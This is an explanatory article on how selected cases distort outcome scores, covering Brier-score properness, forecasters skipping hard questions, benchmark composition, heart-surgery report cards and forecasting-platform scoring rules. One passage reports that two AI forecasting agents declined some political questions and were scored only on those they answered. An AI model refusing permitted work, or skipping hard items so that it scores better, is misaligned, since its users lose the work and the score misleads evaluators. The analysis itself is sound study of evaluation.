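# Judging forecasters and AI systems by outcomes when the cases are selected

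## How can a good score come from an easy set of cases?

An outcome metric is a score computed from what happened in a set of cases. Examples include the share of a forecaster's predictions that came true, the death rate among a surgeon's patients, and the share of test questions that an AI system answers correctly. Employers, patients and researchers rely on these metrics because they depend mostly on events rather than on the evaluator's impressions. These metrics also reduce a long record to one number, so anyone can rank two surgeons or two AI systems.

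People who read a score usually care about more cases than it covers. A hospital hiring a surgeon wants to know how she will do with all the patients it will send her, including the frail ones. Those patients are the target population, meaning all the cases on which the user of the score wants to know how the forecaster, professional or system would do. The evaluated set is the cases that enter the score. If it is a random sample from the target population, the average results on the two differ only by chance, and the difference tends to shrink as the sample grows. Selection is any process that makes the evaluated set differ systematically from the target population. A surgeon who turns away the frailest patients has selected her evaluated set, and a thousand more operations under the same policy will not bring her death rate closer to the rate for the target population.

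The mechanism is easy to see in forecasting because forecasters state their beliefs as numbers, so the effect of selection can be calculated.

### The Brier score and honest reporting

The usual score for a forecast on a yes-or-no question is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

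The score comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters often found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their marks than to work out the weather, and so ended up "playing the system". He wanted a scheme that would "influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". (His own version adds up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures run from 0 to 2, twice the modern ones.)

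To see how far he succeeded, suppose that an event has true probability p and the forecaster says q. With probability p the event happens and she scores (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and she scores q². Her expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster controls only q, which appears only in the second term. That term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. If she believes the probability is 0.7, she minimizes her expected score by reporting 0.7. Reporting 0.6 or 0.8 would add 0.01 to it.

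Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper, but many natural-looking scores are not. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, gives the example of dropping the square and scoring the plain distance between forecast and outcome. A forecaster who believes 0.7 then expects a distance of 0.42 if she reports 0.7 but only 0.30 if she reports 1, so she can improve her expected score by exaggerating. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%, has a milder flaw. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) classes the corresponding error rate as proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score.

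### The part of the score that belongs to the question

The first term, p(1 − p), does not depend on the forecast, so even a forecaster who knows every true probability cannot reduce it. The term is 0.25 for a coin flip, 0.09 for an event with a probability of 10% or 90%, and close to zero for a near certainty.

The difficulty of the cases often affects a Brier score more than the forecaster's errors do. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) compares the two effects. A forecast that is wrong by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the expected score, whatever the true probability. A perfect forecaster's expected score is 0.07 higher for an event with a 20% chance than for one with a 10% chance. Hoessly also simulated two medical prediction models with risks drawn from US health survey data, in which 7% of people had osteoporosis and about 26% smoked. A model that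 overstated every osteoporosis risk by ten percentage points had a median Brier score of 0.064, while a model that gave each person's exact probability of smoking had a median of 0.168. Lower Brier scores are better, so comparing the two would favor the faulty model.

Comparing only sets with the same base rate, which is how often the event occurs in a set of cases, does not prevent this. A hundred coin flips have a base rate of 50%, and so do fifty events with a 5% chance mixed with fifty that have a 95% chance, yet a perfect forecaster's expected score is 0.25 on the first set and 0.0475 on the second. In Hoessly's simulations, which include a less extreme pair of sets, noisy forecasts on one set scored 0.179 and beat perfect forecasts on the other, which scored 0.200, although the expected base rate was 50% in both.

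The judge also cannot simply subtract p(1 − p), because nobody observes p. A question resolves once, yes or no, and it is unclear what its "true probability" even means. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, from the journal of the forecasting platform Metaculus, illustrates the problem with a story in which King Odysseus hears that the oracle of Delphi has a Brier score of 0.085 and asks whether she answered only easy questions. If every question were equally hard, an ideal forecaster would reach 0.085 only where the true probabilities were about 9% or 91%. So the oracle must have had fairly easy questions, but the king cannot tell from the score alone whether she was any good at them.

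*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), a standard treatment of the theory, calls scores directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Otherwise, the difference between two average scores reflects both the forecasters' skill and how predictable their cases were.

### Ann and Ben

The mixture of questions can make scores badly misleading. For example, a platform offers 100 questions, of which fifty are coin flips (p = 0.5) and fifty concern nearly certain events (p = 0.95). Ann answers all 100 with the true probability. Ben skips the coin flips and answers 0.85 on each of the other fifty, which is too low by 0.1.

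| | Expected score, p = 0.5 | Expected score, p = 0.95 | Average over the questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 |
| Ben | no answer | 0.0575 | 0.0575 |

Ben ranks first by a wide margin, but Ann has the better expected score on every question he answered, 0.0475 against his 0.0575. If the platform had required Ben to answer the coin flips as well, and he had given each its correct probability, his expected score over the whole set would have been 0.154, which is worse than hers.

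Ben would still have a better expected score than Ann if his forecasts were much worse, for example if he gave a probability of 0.64 to events that happen 19 times in 20. Ann could cut her expected score by two thirds, from 0.149 to 0.0475, by dropping the fifty coin flips, without learning anything about the world.

These figures are expected scores, and actual scores will vary around them. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives a rule of thumb for two people who answer the same 100 questions with forecasts that typically differ by about 0.1. Their average scores must differ by more than 0.02 before luck becomes an implausible explanation. Ann is better than Ben by only 0.01 per question, which would be hard to establish even in a fair contest. But Ben's unearned lead from answering easier questions is about 0.09, and luck is very unlikely to remove it. Ann would overtake him only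 if at least 21 of the 50 near-certain events failed to happen, and the expected number is two or three. Adding more questions of the same two kinds would make the wrong ranking even more likely.

The Brier score's guarantee holds in the example, since both forecasters would do best to report what they believe on each question they answer. A strictly proper rule gives a forecaster a reason to be honest on questions that the judge will score, but no reason to answer the hard ones. If she wants a low average, she has a reason to skip them. Brier's formula and the later proofs of properness take the list of occasions as given.

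Ben's example doesn't show how often real forecasters behave as he does. Question choice can also be a sign of a good forecaster. *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, 2017) found that good forecasters tended to select more questions than bad ones. The Brier score doesn't reflect this either, because it is calculated only from the forecasts that people report.

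### Who does the selecting

Ben chose his own evaluated set, and anyone being judged can do the same by declining cases that look likely to go badly. A judge can select cases after seeing the outcomes. For instance, grading only the forecasts about events that happened rewards a forecaster for overstating the chance of everything. Whoever builds a test selects cases by choosing the questions for all contestants. Selection also happens when earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. A bank, for example, finds out whether an applicant repays a loan only if it lends him the money.

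Cases can be selected without anyone trying to improve a score. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) gave forecasting agents built on eight AI models 287 questions about events after July 1, 2026. Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, declined some of the political questions, and the benchmark scored each run only on the questions it answered. The refusals may have had nothing to do with forecasting, but they changed which questions counted toward the score.

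Wang and colleagues convert Brier scores to an index on which a constant forecast of 50% gets 50 and perfect forecasts get 100. With full access to search, the five best models scored between 57 and 58.5. Averaged over the models, scores for single subjects ranged from 49 on culture to 63 on health. Because subjects differ by 14 points and the leaders by little more than one, a model could pass a rival just by skipping part of a subject. Whether the refusals helped or hurt the two OpenAI models depends on whether the questions they declined were harder for them than the rest. The effect may well have been small, but with scores this close, even a small effect could change the ranking.

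Selection by the test's builder is harder to notice, because every forecaster answers the same questions and the comparison looks fair. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens in tests that researchers build from old news. Suppose a company shut down early in 2025. A forecaster could reasonably have been asked in 2024 to predict its revenue for the third quarter of 2025, which turned out to be zero. Newspapers write little about a company after it closes, so a program that generates questions from 2025 news is unlikely to produce that one. The test then contains too few companies that failed, and forecasters who underrate the risk of failure get a better score than they should.

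### An average also weights the questions

The mix of questions in a test can decide which of two forecasters ranks first, even when both answer every question. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a test that has 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 questions about rare events with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who knows only the base rates and reports them expects a Brier score of 0.25 on the first kind and 0.0475 on the second. A forecaster with more information can get a lower, and so better, score by telling which of the events will happen.

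Suppose that half the questions are about rare events and half have even odds. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing special about the even-odds questions. She scores 0 on the first half and 0.25 on the second, for an average of 0.125. A second forecaster has no insight into rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even-odds questions. His average is about 0.1, so he wins with the lower score. Perfect foresight could improve her score by at most 0.0475 per rare-event question, while his partial improvement lowered his score by 0.10 per even-odds question.

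Paleka and colleagues conclude that no amount of skill with very rare events can make up for an inability to tell events with a 40% chance from events with a 60% chance. This is right for a test with equal numbers of questions of each kind, provided that "very rare" means a base rate below about 1%. Telling 40% from 60% lowers the expected Brier score only from 0.25 to 0.24, and foreseeing every event of a kind that happens 5% of the time lowers it by more. But rare events are often the ones people most want to be warned about, and the Brier score gives a missed earthquake the same penalty as a missed football result.

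The order of the two forecasters also depends on the mix of questions. If fewer than about 32 of the 100 questions had even odds and the rest were about rare events, the forecaster who foresees rare events would come first, even though both forecasters would know exactly what they knew before. For this reason, *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026), a statistical paper on comparing two prediction rules, defines the rules' expected scores over a specified target population. It notes that the same two rules can score differently where the outcome is more common or the mix of cases is different. Users can rely on a test average to answer their question only if the test contains each kind of case in roughly the proportion they will meet.

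Test builders often take their mix of topics from whatever source supplies questions in bulk. Paleka and colleagues give the example of ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores AI systems on predictions of future events. Of the 6,402 ForecastBench questions they tabulate, 3,353 concern security and defence, and 3,220 of those come from a single database of armed conflicts. In a plain average over all the questions, predicting changes in that database's conflict counts would make up half the score, and sport about a tenth.

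## Do people turn away hard cases when they are judged by results?

Much of the evidence comes from heart surgery. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of hospitals and individual surgeons, so researchers could check whether surgeons then changed which patients they operated on.

### Two surgeons

Suppose that two surgeons each operate on 100 patients, some at low risk and some at high risk.

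| | Low-risk patients | High-risk patients | Overall death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 50 patients, 1% die | 50 patients, 10% die | 5.5% |
| Surgeon B | 95 patients, 2% die | 5 patients, 15% die | 2.65% |

Either kind of patient would be safer with A. But B's overall death rate is less than half of A's, because she operates on so few high-risk patients. If B had A's mix of patients, her death rate would be 8.5%.

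The usual remedy is risk adjustment, which compares the observed outcomes with those expected given the cases treated. An analyst uses the records of many surgeons' patients to estimate how likely a patient with given risk factors, such as diabetes or heart failure, is to die after the operation. Adding up these probabilities for one surgeon's patients gives the number of deaths to expect if an average surgeon had treated the same people.

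Say that an average surgeon loses 1.5% of low-risk patients and 12% of high-risk patients. With A's patients she would expect 50 × 0.015 + 50 × 0.12 = 6.75 deaths. A had 5.5, so her ratio of observed to expected deaths is 0.81. With B's patients an average surgeon would expect 95 × 0.015 + 5 × 0.12 = 2.025 deaths, and B's 2.65 deaths give her a ratio of 1.31. A ratio below 1 means fewer deaths than expected, so the adjustment puts A first. (Difficulty adjustment for forecasters, a correction for how hard their questions were, follows the same idea.)

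These are long-run figures. Over 100 operations each, the gap between the two ratios would have a standard deviation of about 0.85, which is larger than the true gap of 0.49, so B would often come out ahead by chance.

### Why adjustment leaves a reason to avoid sick patients

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three reasons why a surgeon might prefer healthier patients even when the published figures adjust for risk.

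A surgeon knows things about her patients that the database doesn't record. Two patients may both have "diabetes" on their records although one is far sicker. Suppose an analyst expects 12% of a group of high-risk patients to die, but half of them really have a 6% risk and the other half an 18% risk, and only the surgeon can tell them apart. An average surgeon who declines the sicker half will lose 6% of the patients she operates on in that group. Her ratio of actual to expected deaths for the group will fall from 1 to 0.5 without any improvement in her surgery.

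Avoiding sick patients can improve a surgeon's rating even if the database records everything. Weak surgeons may do almost as well as strong ones with healthy patients but much worse with sick ones. Suppose a surgeon matches the average with low-risk patients but loses 18% of high-risk patients instead of 12%. Her ratio is 1.44 with A's mix of patients, 1.15 with B's, and exactly 1 with only low-risk patients, so she can make herself look average by avoiding high-risk patients. Those patients might benefit, provided that a better surgeon takes them.

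The remaining reason to turn away hard cases is chance. A patient with a 12% risk of death adds about seven times as much variance to a surgeon's death count as a patient with a 1.5% risk. If a surgeon fears a published place at the bottom of the table more than she would enjoy one at the top, she has a reason to avoid high-risk patients even when the risk adjustment is right on average.

### The report cards in New York and Pennsylvania

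In December 1990, New York began publishing report cards on each hospital's death rates for bypass surgery, in which a surgeon uses a grafted vessel to carry blood around a blocked artery. It added individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published report cards on both hospitals and surgeons that November. In a 1996 survey by Schneider and Epstein, which Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said they had more difficulty finding surgeons for severely ill patients.

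Dranove and colleagues looked for the same change in insurance claims from Medicare, the US federal program that covers people aged 65 and over. A study of bypass patients alone would have missed anyone the surgeons refused, so the researchers also followed everyone in Medicare who entered a hospital with a new heart attack between 1987 and 1994, about 1.77 million people. A heart attack is an emergency and patients usually stay at the first hospital they reach, so surgeons have little influence over who is in this group. Of the patients admitted in 1994, about 16% had bypass surgery within a year.

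The researchers measured how ill patients were by hospital spending on them in the year before admission. This measure is crude, but it comes from earlier bills and not from the surgeons whom the state was grading. The researchers then compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania with the change in other states. The averages changed as follows between 1990 and 1994.

| Average hospital spending in the previous year | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states |
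|---|---|---|
| Heart attack patients | $3,110 to $3,373 (up 8.5%) | $2,660 to $2,910 (up 9.4%) |
| Bypass patients | $4,850 to $4,511 (down 7.0%) | $3,657 to $3,660 (no change) |

Heart attack patients became slightly sicker everywhere, at about the same pace. Bypass patients became healthier in the two states with report cards but not elsewhere, except in the neighboring states of Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, where the severity of their illness fell by 1.6%. After adjusting for the type of hospital and other factors, the researchers estimated a relative fall in bypass patients' severity of about 4% to 5%.

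Refusals explain only part of this shift. The average bypass patient became healthier largely because surgeons operated on more of the healthier patients. The report cards raised the share of heart attack patients who had bypass surgery within a year by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%. The whole increase was among patients who had not been in a hospital the year before. Among the sicker patients, who had been in a hospital that year, the chance of a bypass hardly changed in the main estimates, but it fell by about one percentage point when the researchers compared the two states only with their three neighbors.

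The figures for angioplasty, in which a doctor opens a blocked artery from the inside with a balloon, are a clearer sign that sick patients lost care. Among the sicker heart attack patients, the share who had an angioplasty within a year fell by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points from 8.8%. The bypass report cards did not cover angioplasty, but in the early 1990s New York also became the first state to publish deaths after angioplasty, according to Relias Media's *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting*, and this may explain some of the fall.

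The sicker patients also did worse. The share readmitted to a hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about two percentage points, in a period when the rate for all heart attack patients was about 9%. Second heart attacks rose by about 0.4 points. Deaths rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis and by a smaller, statistically insignificant amount in another. Healthier patients did slightly better, and their readmissions for heart failure fell by 0.2 points. Hospital spending on the average patient rose by about 4%. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had harmed patients overall, at least in the short run.

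The main weakness of this study is that only two states adopted the policy, so anything else that changed in their heart care at the same time could be mistaken for the policy's effect. The researchers still found harm to sicker patients when they used only neighboring states for comparison, and when they allowed the two states to have their own trend. The increase in spending was no longer statistically significant in either test.

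It is also unclear how the harm came about. In the main estimates, fewer than two in every hundred sicker patients missed out on an angioplasty, and about two more in every hundred were readmitted with heart failure. The missed angioplasties can't explain all the extra readmissions, even if each one led to a readmission. The researchers point to longer delays before treatment, which they observed, and to general caution about invasive procedures, which they could not measure directly.

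### Why other studies found that New York's patients gained

Two earlier studies of the same program had much more favorable findings. *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan and colleagues, 1994) covered all 57,187 patients who had bypass surgery without other heart surgery in the state from 1989 to 1992. The share who died in the hospital fell from 3.52% to 2.78%. The risk-adjusted rate fell more, by 41% (from 4.17% to 2.45%), because hospitals recorded patients as sicker each year.

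Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998), in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*, used Medicare data to test whether the state's elderly patients were losing access to surgery. The share of these patients who had their bypass in another state fell from 12.5% in 1987 to 11.3% in 1992, though it would have been expected to rise if New York's surgeons were refusing patients. Heart attack patients in New York also became more likely to have a bypass. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33% in New York and by 19% nationwide, before adjustment for risk.

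The main difference between the studies is whom they counted. When Dranove and colleagues applied their method to bypass patients alone, they too found an improvement. Deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point more in the report-card states than elsewhere, close to the 0.7 points Peterson and colleagues found for deaths within 30 days. Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall to a healthier group of patients, as if the whole state had moved from surgeon A's mix toward surgeon B's.

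Their figures do not quite prove this. The one-point fall barely shrinks when they adjust for whether a patient had been in a hospital the year before, so either the selection depended on differences that the claims data do not show, or surgery improved. Their results for heart attack patients cannot show which explanation is right, because only about a quarter of elderly bypass patients had just had a heart attack, and surgeons may have become better at treating the rest.

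The findings on access are easier to reconcile. Both teams found that bypass surgery after a heart attack became more common. Peterson and colleagues reported this as evidence that patients had not lost access, which is true of the average patient. Dranove and colleagues split the patients by how ill they had been and found that surgery became more common only among the healthier ones.

The studies also disagree about whether bypass patients became sicker or healthier. Hannan and colleagues relied on risk factors in a clinical database that the state used to grade the hospitals. A risk-adjusted rate is normally the ratio of observed to expected deaths multiplied by an overall average rate. If Hannan and colleagues calculated theirs this way, their figures imply that the expected death rate of New York's bypass patients rose by about a third in three years. If patients were no sicker in 1992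 than in 1989, the improvement was the 21% fall in the raw death rate, not the 41% fall in the risk-adjusted rate. Peterson and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing raw death rates, but raw rates also fall when surgeons choose healthier patients.

Some of the improvement would probably have happened without publication. Ghali, Ash and colleagues, in *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (1997), examined Massachusetts, which published no such figures at the time. Its death rate after bypass surgery fell from 4.7% in 1990 to 3.3% in 1994, or by 42% after risk adjustment. But Hannan, in *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery*, found that risk-adjusted deaths among Medicare patients stayed about level in most regions between 1994 and 1999. They fell significantly in New Jersey, the only region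 that started a program in those years. This fits the view that publication improves surgery, but the evidence of improvement comes from one state, and the study again counted only patients who had the operation.

The Commonwealth Fund's *Patients may be making fatal mistake ignoring bypass ratings* (2006) describes a study of published ratings at 31 New York hospitals between 1989 and 2002. Patients of highly rated surgeons or hospitals were about half as likely to die as patients of poorly rated ones. The study found no evidence that patients used the ratings to choose a surgeon or hospital, so any gain from publishing them must have come mostly from changes that hospitals and surgeons made. However, a provider who earned a high rating by avoiding sick patients would continue to have fewer deaths by continuing to avoid them.

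Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, note that most pooled analyses of public reporting find a positive effect and possibly fewer deaths, but that the individual studies differ so much that the average is hard to interpret. Publishing death rates probably encouraged some hospitals to improve and also shifted surgery toward healthier patients. The evidence for the shift is better, because Dranove and colleagues could compare bypass patients with a group that surgeons had not chosen.

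### Angioplasty, and the patients New York stopped counting

Later research has mostly concerned angioplasty, which doctors call percutaneous coronary intervention or PCI. Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues (2012), in *Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes*, compared Medicare heart attack patients in New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, which published results, with those in seven nearby states that did not. In 2010, 37.7% of patients in the reporting states had an angioplasty, against 42.7% in the others. After risk adjustment, the odds of having one were 18% lower in the reporting states. Among patients with cardiogenic shock (when the heart can no longer pump enough blood to the body) or cardiac arrest, the rates were 41.5% in the reporting states and 46.7% in the others.

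A gap between states might have existed before anyone published anything, so the researchers also looked at Massachusetts before and after it began reporting.

| Share of patients who had an angioplasty | Before reporting | After reporting |
|---|---|---|
| All heart attacks, Massachusetts | 40.6% | 41.1% |
| All heart attacks, non-reporting states | 41.8% | 45.6% |
| Shock or cardiac arrest, Massachusetts | 44.2% | 43.9% |
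| Shock or cardiac arrest, non-reporting states | 36.6% | 44.8% |

Both relative changes are statistically significant, but doctors in Massachusetts did not treat noticeably fewer patients than before. The changes arose because angioplasty became more common in the other states. Reporting may have kept doctors in Massachusetts from increasing their use of it too. But for patients in shock or cardiac arrest, the other states started well below Massachusetts and ended level with it, so they may just have been catching up.

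Overall deaths from heart attacks did not differ between reporting and non-reporting states. The Harvard School of Public Health's *Heart attack patients in states with public reporting less likely to receive* (2012), a press release on the study, gives two possible explanations for the lower treatment rates. Doctors may have feared bad results, or they may have skipped procedures that were futile or unnecessary. Equal death rates seem to weakly favor the second explanation. If one in twenty of the missing angioplasties would have saved a life, the death rate in the reporting states would be a quarter of a percentage point higher, and a study of this size could easily miss that.

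A policy change in New York offers a more direct test. In 2006 the state stopped counting heart attack patients in cardiogenic shock in its public angioplasty reports, first as a trial and then permanently from 2008. If doctors had been avoiding these patients to protect their published results, they should have treated more of them after the change.

New York doctors did treat more of these patients after the change in public reporting. McCabe and colleagues studied 45,977 heart attack patients in shock, a quarter of them in New York and the rest in four comparison states, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016) reports that, after adjustment for patient characteristics, patients in New York were 28% more likely to have an angioplasty after the change, compared with a 9% increase in the other states. Deaths in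 the hospital also fell significantly faster in New York, which would be surprising if doctors had previously skipped only futile procedures.

A second study makes the effect of the exclusion look less certain. *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York* (Bangalore, Guo and colleagues, 2016) compared New York with other states, including Michigan. Healio (2016) gives these angioplasty rates for 2,126 matched patients in New York and Michigan.

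| | 2002–2005 | 2006–2007 | 2008 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 31.1% | 39.8% | 40.7% |
| Michigan | 41.2% | 52.6% | 57.8% |

New York's rate rose by almost ten points, but Michigan's rose by more than sixteen without the same policy change. A comparison with Michigan alone therefore gives no sign that the exclusion had an effect. McCabe and colleagues had a much larger sample and compared more states, so their result deserves more weight, but the size of the effect depends on which states are compared. Both studies found that New York's doctors still treated fewer of these patients than doctors elsewhere.

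The exclusion may also have changed how hospitals recorded patients. Once the published figures left out patients in shock, a hospital had a reason to record shock in a borderline patient who had an angioplasty, because his death would then not count. Adding such patients to the shock group would raise its recorded treatment rate and lower its recorded death rate, even if nobody received different care.

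### What recorded risk factors miss

The same incentive applies to every risk factor used in an adjustment. In the example of the two surgeons, suppose B records twelve of her 95 low-risk patients as high-risk. Her expected deaths rise from 2.025 to 3.285, and her ratio falls from 1.31 to 0.81, slightly below A's. If every surgeon did this, the reference risks would eventually fall, and whoever exaggerated most would have the advantage. Recorded risk can also rise for honest reasons. Hospitals that never noted a patient's diabetes may start to do so when it affects their rating, and the published figures don't distinguish this from exaggeration.

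In an editorial on the study by Joynt and colleagues, summarized by MDedge, the cardiologist Mauro Moscucci suggested that hospitals in reporting states may code risk factors more fully. Risk adjustment would then make their patients' death rates look better, which might hide the harm from denying care to some of them.

Referral causes a second problem, because good surgeons tend to receive the hardest cases, as they should. In the earlier example, the database gives a group of patients a 12% risk, but half of them really have an 18% risk. If other doctors send only the sicker half to an excellent surgeon, and she loses a fifth fewer of them than an average surgeon would, then 14.4% of her patients from this group die. Her ratio of actual to predicted deaths is 1.2, so she looks worse than average because her colleagues trust her with the sicker patients.

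Dranove and colleagues found signs of such sorting. After the report cards appeared, heart attack patients at teaching hospitals in the two states were substantially more ill than before, while those at the others were not. Bypass patients at non-teaching hospitals were much healthier than before, while those at teaching hospitals were about as ill. The sorting may have helped patients, but if the risk factors understate how ill the transferred patients are, the hospitals that accept them get worse ratings than they should.

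The usual check on a risk model does not detect this. Hannan and colleagues divided New York's patients into ten levels of severity and found no significant difference between actual and predicted deaths at any level. This shows that the model was right on average at each level across the state, but the result would be the same if one surgeon received all the sicker patients in a level and another received all the healthier ones.

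Unmeasured severity matters more as a procedure becomes safer. In the 1990s, most patients who died after angioplasty (PCI) had suffered a complication of it, so a death was a reasonable sign of poor work. According to *Cause and preventability of in-hospital mortality after PCI*, which reviews 1,163 deaths, more recent research finds that complications rarely cause deaths after the procedure. Most of these patients die because they were already very ill. Most of the variation in the death rate then reflects the cases and not the doctor's skill, just as part of a Brier score depends on the question and not the forecaster.

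Dranove and colleagues suggest grading hospitals on everyone who arrives with an illness instead of everyone who has an elective operation. If a hospital refused to operate on a heart attack patient, his outcome would then still count in its grade. California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness during the study period, and the researchers found no robust evidence that doctors there shifted treatment toward healthier patients. But those reports used cruder data, and the researchers doubted that the reports influenced doctors much. They add that school report cards have the same issues, since a school could raise its average by keeping weak pupils out of the tested group.

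## How does a forecaster gain by choosing which questions to answer?

Most public forecasting platforms let people answer whichever questions they like. Skipping a question can change a forecaster's rank, and how much it changes depends on how the platform combines her scores.

Any method of combining scores treats a skipped question as if the forecaster had earned some particular score on it. If she cares only about her overall score, she should answer a question when she expects to score better on it than she would by skipping it.

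| How the platform combines scores | Skipping a question is like | Answering helps if she expects |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | scoring her own average | to beat her own average |
| Sum of points for beating chance | forecasting 50% | to beat a 50% forecast |
| Sum of points for beating other forecasters | matching their average score | to beat their average score |
| Average of points for beating other forecasters | repeating her own average lead | a lead above her own average |
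| Brier score, with the group's median forecast in each blank | forecasting the median | to beat the median forecast |

### Averages

Suppose a forecaster has answered n questions with an average Brier score of S, and she expects to score x on the next one. Her new average will be

(nS + x) / (n + 1) = S + (x − S) / (n + 1)

This is lower than S, and so better, only if x is less than S.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, work out which questions a forecaster who knows the true probabilities should answer to improve her average score. Her expected score on each question is p(1 − p), so she should answer only when p is close enough to 0 or 1 to bring that below her average. Ann, who averaged 0.149 in the earlier example, should skip every question with a probability between about 18% and 82%. If she lowers her average to 0.0475 by dropping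 the coin flips, she should skip everything between 5% and 95%. The range she should skip widens as her average improves, and she would get the lowest expected average by answering only the most certain question on the platform.

Some forecasts would worsen Ann's average of 0.149 whatever happened. A forecast of 40%, for example, scores 0.16 at best. Sempere and Lawsen show that if a forecaster's average is b², with b below one half, any forecast between b and 1 − b will worsen it. For Ann, that range is 39% to 61%.

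To gain from skipping questions, a forecaster has to recognize which ones are easy for her. An overconfident forecaster who says 95% about events that happen 80% of the time expects to score 0.0475 on them but will average 0.18. Knowing the limits of one's knowledge is a skill, but Sempere and Lawsen argue that platforms should not reward people for finding easier questions when users need answers to the hard ones. They also note that Good Judgment, a forecasting company, picks its professional "superforecasters" from the top 2% on its public site, Good Judgment Open, so a good score there can help a forecaster get professional work.

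### Points for beating chance

A platform can't fix this by adding up Brier scores, because the lowest total would go to whoever answered nothing. It needs a score that is positive for a good forecast. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines one called the baseline score. For a yes-no question it is

baseline score = 100 × (ln P − ln 0.5) / ln 2 = 100 × (log₂ P + 1)

where P is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50% gets 0. A forecast of 80% gets +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. The formula uses a logarithm instead of a squared error, and it is also strictly proper. Metaculus prefers logarithms because they are more sensitive to differences between forecasts below 10% or above 90%, and it particularly wants good forecasts of rare, consequential events.

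A forecaster who knows the true probability never expects a negative baseline score. She expects 0 on a coin flip, +3 on an event with a 60% chance, +28 at 80% and +71 at 95%. If the platform adds up the scores, answering every question doesn't lower her expected total. Ann would expect 3,568 points from her 100 questions and Ben 3,202 from his 50, so the sum ranks them correctly.

However, nobody has time to answer every question, and the easy ones add the most to a forecaster's score. A question with a 95% chance adds about 25 times as much to the expected score as one with a 60% chance. If Ben found six more near-certain questions that Ann had missed, he would overtake her even though he would still be the worse forecaster.

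A forecaster could also copy other people. Metaculus shows a "community prediction", a median of all forecasts, weighted toward recent ones, which is usually better than most of the individual forecasts. In 2021 Metaculus used an older points system, which also rewarded answering many questions. *Alignment Problems* reports that one of its two authors, then among the top 50 forecasters on the site, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months just by copying the community prediction. Sempere and Lawsen also found that at least one of the top ten had done worse per question than the community prediction.

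### Points for beating other forecasters

A platform can take account of difficulty by comparing people who answered the same question. Suppose the true probability is p, one forecaster says q and another says c. The expected difference between their Brier scores is

[p(1 − p) + (q − p)²] − [p(1 − p) + (c − p)²] = (q − p)² − (c − p)²

The part of the score that belongs to the question cancels, and only the two forecasters' errors remain. The peer score on Metaculus does the same with logarithms:

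peer score = 100 × (ln P − average of ln Pᵢ)

Here P is again the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and the Pᵢ are the probabilities the other forecasters gave to it. The peer scores on a question add to zero. If Ann and Ben were the only forecasters, she would expect about +5 on each near-certain question and he would expect about −5, so these easy questions would no longer help him.

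If the platform adds up peer scores and gives 0 for a skipped question, a forecaster should answer whenever she expects to beat the average score of the others. She can do this by entering the average of their forecasts. Suppose three people forecast 40%, 60% and 80%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, average 0.187 if the event happens and 0.387 if it doesn't. If she enters 60%, she will score 0.16 or 0.36, which beats their average score by 0.027 either way. Sempere and Lawsen prove that this holds for any set of forecasts. A person who knows nothing about a question therefore does better to copy the average than to skip it. Sempere and Lawsen add that copied forecasts make the crowd slower to react to news, because people who copy on many questions rarely come back to update.

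Copying helps a forecaster much less if the platform compares people with the median instead. Each day, the accuracy score on Good Judgment Open subtracts the median forecaster's Brier score from the forecaster's own (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020, *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*). Anyone who copies the median forecast on a yes-no question therefore gets about zero. Metaculus makes copying harder by hiding the community prediction, by default for two or three days after a question opens.

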